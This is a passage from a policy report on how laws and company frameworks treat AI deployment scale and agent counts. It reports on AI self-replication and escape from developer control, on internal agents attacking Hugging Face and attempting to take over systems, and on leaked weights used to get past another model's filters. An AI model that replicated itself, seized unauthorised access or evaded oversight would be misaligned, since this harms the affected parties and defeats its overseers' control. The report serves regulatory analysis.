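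A leak of one company's model weights can also force another company to stop its own model. In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to get around the filters on a second company's more capable model. The second company can't stop the leaked model, so it withdraws its own. It considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. It restores the service only after training its defences against a copy of the leaked model.

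A self-replicating system would start copies of itself on machines that nobody had authorised it to use. Ordinary sub-agents aren't self-replicating in this sense, because they run on the developer's or deployer's server and stop when the server stops. To escape the developer's or deployer's control, a copy would need access to the weights and to suitable chips somewhere else.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on individual tasks that self-replication would require. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute cautions that these results don't show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions. Passing separate tests is also easier than completing the whole sequence. If replication took four steps with an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each, a single attempt would succeed about 13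 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). The chance would be higher with repeated attempts and lower against real security teams.

If copies did replicate, stopping only some of them might not work for long. If 90 per cent were removed and the rest doubled every day, the original number would be back in less than four days. Real growth would depend on finding enough suitable chips. That gives cloud companies a chance to notice the copies, because a large model needs expensive hardware that somebody owns and pays for.

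## How laws and company policies treat deployment scale

Few rules limit how many copies of a model a developer runs on its own chips, or even require a record of the number. Most AI laws and company policies depend on factors such as how much computation the model's training took or what the model can do, which stay the same when it goes from a thousand copies to a hundred thousand.

### Thresholds for training and revenue

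Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then has to test the model for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guides.

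California and New York both reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers. California defines these as developers with annual revenue over $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. New York's original text used the cost of computing instead, but lawmakers agreed to replace this with California's revenue figure, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also sets its threshold at $500 million.

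The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts those used to train a model, but not those used to answer customers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and customers give it 100,000 tasks a day at first and ten million a day two years later. If one task in a million goes wrong, the expected number of failures rises from one every ten days to ten a day. The training figure stays the same, so the hundredfold rise in use triggers no new duty under the threshold. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI implies that the company's hardware for running models performed about 10²⁵ operations a day, as many as the EU threshold for an entire training run.

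Although revenue grows with use, the revenue test has a single threshold, so a developer whose revenue rises from $600 million to $60 billion is a large frontier developer throughout. A company that only uses other people's models isn't a developer, so the housing company with 5,000 billing agents would remain outside the California and New York laws even if it had five million.

A training threshold still has practical advantages. The developer knows how much computation a model's training used before releasing it, so a regulator can require tests before anyone is harmed. Usage figures are available only after release. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also describes training computation as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow.

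Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many:

| Training computation | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| Over 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

These totals may not match the number of regulated models, because some of the models may never go on sale in Europe or America and the rules may also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Epoch AI separately projected over 200 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030, with a range from 61 to 528 depending on investment and competition. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

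A regulator can use such forecasts to plan for the number of models it will have to examine, but not for the amount of work those models will do. Kumar and Manning assume that computing power for AI grows 4.1-fold a year, and that the share used for anything other than training released models rises from 60 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent in 2028. On these assumptions, the computing power for running models and for research experiments grows about 80-fold in three years (4.1³ × 70 ÷ 60), while the median forecast of the number of models above 10²⁵ grows five- or sixfold.

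A threshold could also be set relative to the largest training run, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. It would cover an estimated median of 14 to 16 new models a year, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly level. But if a regulator applied it to models already on the market, an older model could drop out of scope while businesses were still running millions of copies of it.

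### Where the number of users matters

The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the training threshold for the same duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, two of which concern reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes if the model is available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". The other is "the number of registered end-users", for which the annex sets no figure.

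Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't automatically bring a model under the stricter rules, because the Commission weighs that criterion along with others, such as the model's size, autonomy and access to tools. The figure also counts customers rather than how much they use the model. The housing company is one business user whether it runs one agent or 5,000, and a firm that downloads open weights without registering may not be counted at all.

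The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left these criteria in Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged but made user numbers relevant to enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems "integrated into a very large online platform or very large online search engine". It also supervises most systems whose maker developed the underlying model, so platform size matters most when a platform builds its assistant on another company's model.

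The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines those very large services as ones with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold.

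OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, have an outside audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, and that the Commission can revoke the designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year.

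ChatGPT's designation under the DSA is the clearest case of an AI product acquiring duties because so many people use it, but those duties may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search is only part of what people use ChatGPT for. They think the chat function is arguably a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. The 159.1 million does not include agents that businesses run on the same model or agents that OpenAI runs for its own research.

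### Use inside the company

AI agents that a company uses internally have no outside users and bring in no revenue directly. But OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic reportedly runs about 30,000 internal agents at a time. California and New York are unusual in having rules for internal use.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the framework must cover risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of that risk. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the timing as "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". According to the legislation tracker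 Plural Policy, the summaries are confidential, so the public can't check what developers report.

A developer that went from 3,000 to 30,000 internal agents between two summaries would have good reason to mention it, but the law doesn't expressly require it to report the number. The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a developer has to assess. It covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving particular kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a million copies each stole $1,500 from a different customer, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the developer could argue that these were a million separate incidents.

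New York will require similar frameworks. According to PolicyRisk, another legislation tracker, these frameworks must include rules for internal use, and from January 2027 a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure. The text published by the New York State Senate includes a statement of intent that developers' care should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The statement sets no threshold, but a regulator could cite it when asking a developer how many agents it runs, since a larger number can increase the scale of the risks.

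### The developers' own policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all link safeguards mainly to what a model can do. For example, a developer adds protections if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks or automate AI research. None of them has a threshold based on the number of running copies.

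Capability is a sensible basis for rules on some of these risks. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one copy used by a malicious person is enough to create the danger, and a million copies of a model without that ability would not create it. For fraud, sabotage of research or unauthorised access to computers, the number of copies matters more, because each copy is another chance for something to go wrong.

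Some capability thresholds depend indirectly on how many copies of a model are running. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one sign of the highest level of self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Whether a company observes this depends partly on how many copies it can run. The same model might meet this criterion at a company with a million spare chips but not at one with a thousand.

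Google DeepMind came closest to basing its safety requirements on scale itself. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews, previously required only before outside releases, to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The reviews still depend first on a model's capabilities, and the company did not announce how many copies count as large-scale. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports. These could describe how many agents the company runs and how it monitors them, but the policy does not set a number of agents above which Anthropic must add safeguards.

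OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates how a capability threshold limits access. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access within days to paying ChatGPT users and companies that build software on the model. OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

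OpenAI restricted who could use Astra and for what. This probably kept the number of copies down at first, but only as a side effect. If ten approved testers each went from running ten agents to running 10,000, the list of testers would not change. Separate rate limits might prevent such a jump, but the developer can raise them at any time.

### Five ways to measure scale

A rule based on deployment scale would need a measure that regulators can check, that companies can't easily manipulate, and that rises and falls with the danger.

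| Measure | Can anyone measure it? | Can a company game it? | Does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Yes, on the server | Yes, by giving each copy more work | Weakly |
| Inference computing power | Yes, and outsiders can estimate it | Partly, by moving work elsewhere | Weakly |
| Actions with outside effects | Only where the deployer logs them | Yes, by bundling actions | Best of the five |
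| Users | Yes, many services already count them | Partly, through the definition of a user | Mainly for harm to users |
| Agents per supervisor | Yes, but not how closely the supervisor looks | Easily, by naming supervisors on paper | Indirectly |

Suppose a homework chatbot has 20,000 conversations open and no tools, while a finance company runs 200 agents that can make payments. The chatbot is the larger deployment by number of running copies, number of users and probably computing power. But only the agents can take actions with outside effects, and they could empty someone's bank account.

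Running copies are easy for a deployer to count, at least once it has decided whether to include those waiting on disk. A limit would be easy to evade. On Dean's thousand hypothetical chips, the owner could switch from 440,000 slow copies to a thousand fast ones. This would cost most of the total output, so a company wouldn't do it lightly, but relabelling costs nothing. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an ordinary agent swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one program breaks a job into steps and sends each step to the model separately. A company could call that arrangement a hundred agents or a single agent with a hundred prompts. (Newport later added that his description fits coding tools and could mislead readers about the Hugging Face attack.)

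Inference computing power is harder to hide, because it takes chips and electricity that somebody has to buy. But a fixed limit on it loosens over time. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for only a factor of about 1.3. If lower profit margins don't account for much of the rest, the same computing power can do roughly ten times as much work each year as the year before. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the amount of work steady.

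Actions with outside effects, such as payments, emails, logins and changes to other people's files, are the closest match to the *n* in the formula for expected failures. They differ greatly in what they can damage, so a count would need to sort them into categories. An agent can also write one short program that sends 10,000 emails, which a poorly designed log would record as a single action. In the 2026 incidents, several agents reached outsiders by routes nobody had planned for, so the most dangerous actions may be missing from the deployer's count.

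Counting users works well for the harms the DSA addresses, such as illegal content or damage to minors' wellbeing, because these grow with the audience. However, services report their own numbers, and some are close to the threshold. Roblox estimated 46.6 million monthly users in the EU, so a fall of less than 4 per cent would take it below.

Of the five, only agents per supervisor relates activity to the people available to check it. But a fixed ratio could be strict or meaningless. In the earlier example, one person could supervise half an agent when reading every action and 50 agents when reading one in a hundred. A limit of twenty would forbid the second arrangement. Yet unless the rule also specified how much the supervisor must read, a company could comply by assigning twenty agents to someone who reads none of their actions.

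No single measure passes all three tests. A regulator could use computing power, which is the hardest to conceal, to decide which companies have to report, and then use outside actions to decide how much monitoring each one needs.

### Should the law cap the number?

In September 2026 the management scholar Tom Davenport called for a legal ban on large agent swarms. A ban is attractive because it applies before anything has gone wrong, without a regulator having to prove that a particular agent was dangerous or that a company had been careless. Staff also have a better chance of intervening in time when a group of agents is small enough for them to follow.

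The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard such a ban would be to write. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, so a law against deliberately starting a large group might not have applied. A law based on the total number of agents a company runs would have applied, but it would also have covered ordinary services that run millions of unrelated tasks. The most relevant number may be how many agents could communicate if the barriers between them failed, which OpenAI misjudged.

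Any particular limit would also be arbitrary. A cap of 1,000 agents per group would have forbidden the 10,000 that OpenAI says solved a famous mathematical problem, but allowed 700 to attack a company. Lawmakers often have to draw arbitrary lines, but when they set speed limits, they normally have accident records to guide them. There is no comparable record of how damage changes with the size of a group of agents.

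A cap could also do real damage where tasks are independent. A hospital that uses 2,000 agents to check 2,000 patients' prescriptions for dangerous combinations would have to leave half the patients waiting under a cap of 1,000, even if no agent could change a prescription. If extra agents add little on hard problems, as Naam argues, a cap would slow research less than the number of agents removed would suggest.

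That example supports the objection that permissions matter more than numbers. Rao describes a dispute over the Hugging Face incident, which security sceptics see as an ordinary failure involving badly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. On this view, the remedy is to remove access that agents don't need. OpenAI's own tests give this view some support, because its model tried to take over other systems less than a hundredth as often with the instructions and software that customers get.

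Permissions also fail, and having more agents makes it more likely that one of them finds the gap. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with 1,000 agents and 86 per cent with 20,000. If they can communicate, the one that succeeds can tell the rest. Tight permissions are probably the better first step because they reduce the damage a group of any size can do, but the group's size still matters.

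### Reporting and conditions for growth

Requiring companies to report how many agents they run would restrict them much less than a cap. Developers could give regulators their average and highest number of agents running at once, their inference computing power and the number of people monitoring the agents. These figures wouldn't be hard to obtain, since OpenAI already measures agent-workdays inside its research organisation. California could add them to the summaries of internal risk. In Europe, when the AI Office supervises companies' AI systems, it can already order the companies to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and it could try using that power to ask how many agents they run.

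Companies may object that such figures reveal their plans to competitors, but filing them confidentially would largely solve this. A stronger objection is that reporting a number does not by itself prevent anything. The figures would mainly give regulators a record they now lack, so that in a few years they could compare incidents with the amount of activity instead of guessing at a safe limit. For this to work, all developers would need to count the same way, including sub-agents and applying the same rule to agents that are waiting.

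A third proposal is to let a company run as many agents as it can oversee. Air traffic control works roughly like this. When a sector would have more aircraft than its controllers can handle, the authorities delay some of them instead of setting one limit for all airspace. For agents, the rule might require reviewers to examine every serious alarm within an hour. The company in the earlier example had 10,000 alarms a day and needed about a hundred reviewers. To double its activity, it would have to hire about a hundred more or halve its rate of false alarms.

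Such a condition avoids an arbitrary number and rewards better monitoring, but a company could game it by making its monitor less sensitive so that it raises fewer alarms. A regulator would have to test the monitor with planted bad acts and check that the catch rate holds as activity grows. Small deployers might find these tests expensive, so the condition would probably need a minimum size, which brings back part of the problem of choosing a number. The regulator could also require comprehension audits, because a company can answer every alarm promptly without understanding what its agents are building.

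Existing law ties human oversight only weakly to the number of agents deployed. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The July amendments postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. The article sets no ratio of agents to people, but a deployer that goes from 50 agents to 5,000 with the same single supervisor might struggle to show that its oversight is still commensurate with the risk. The duty probably won't apply to most office agents, including those that do bookkeeping or send repair bills, because they won't count as high-risk.
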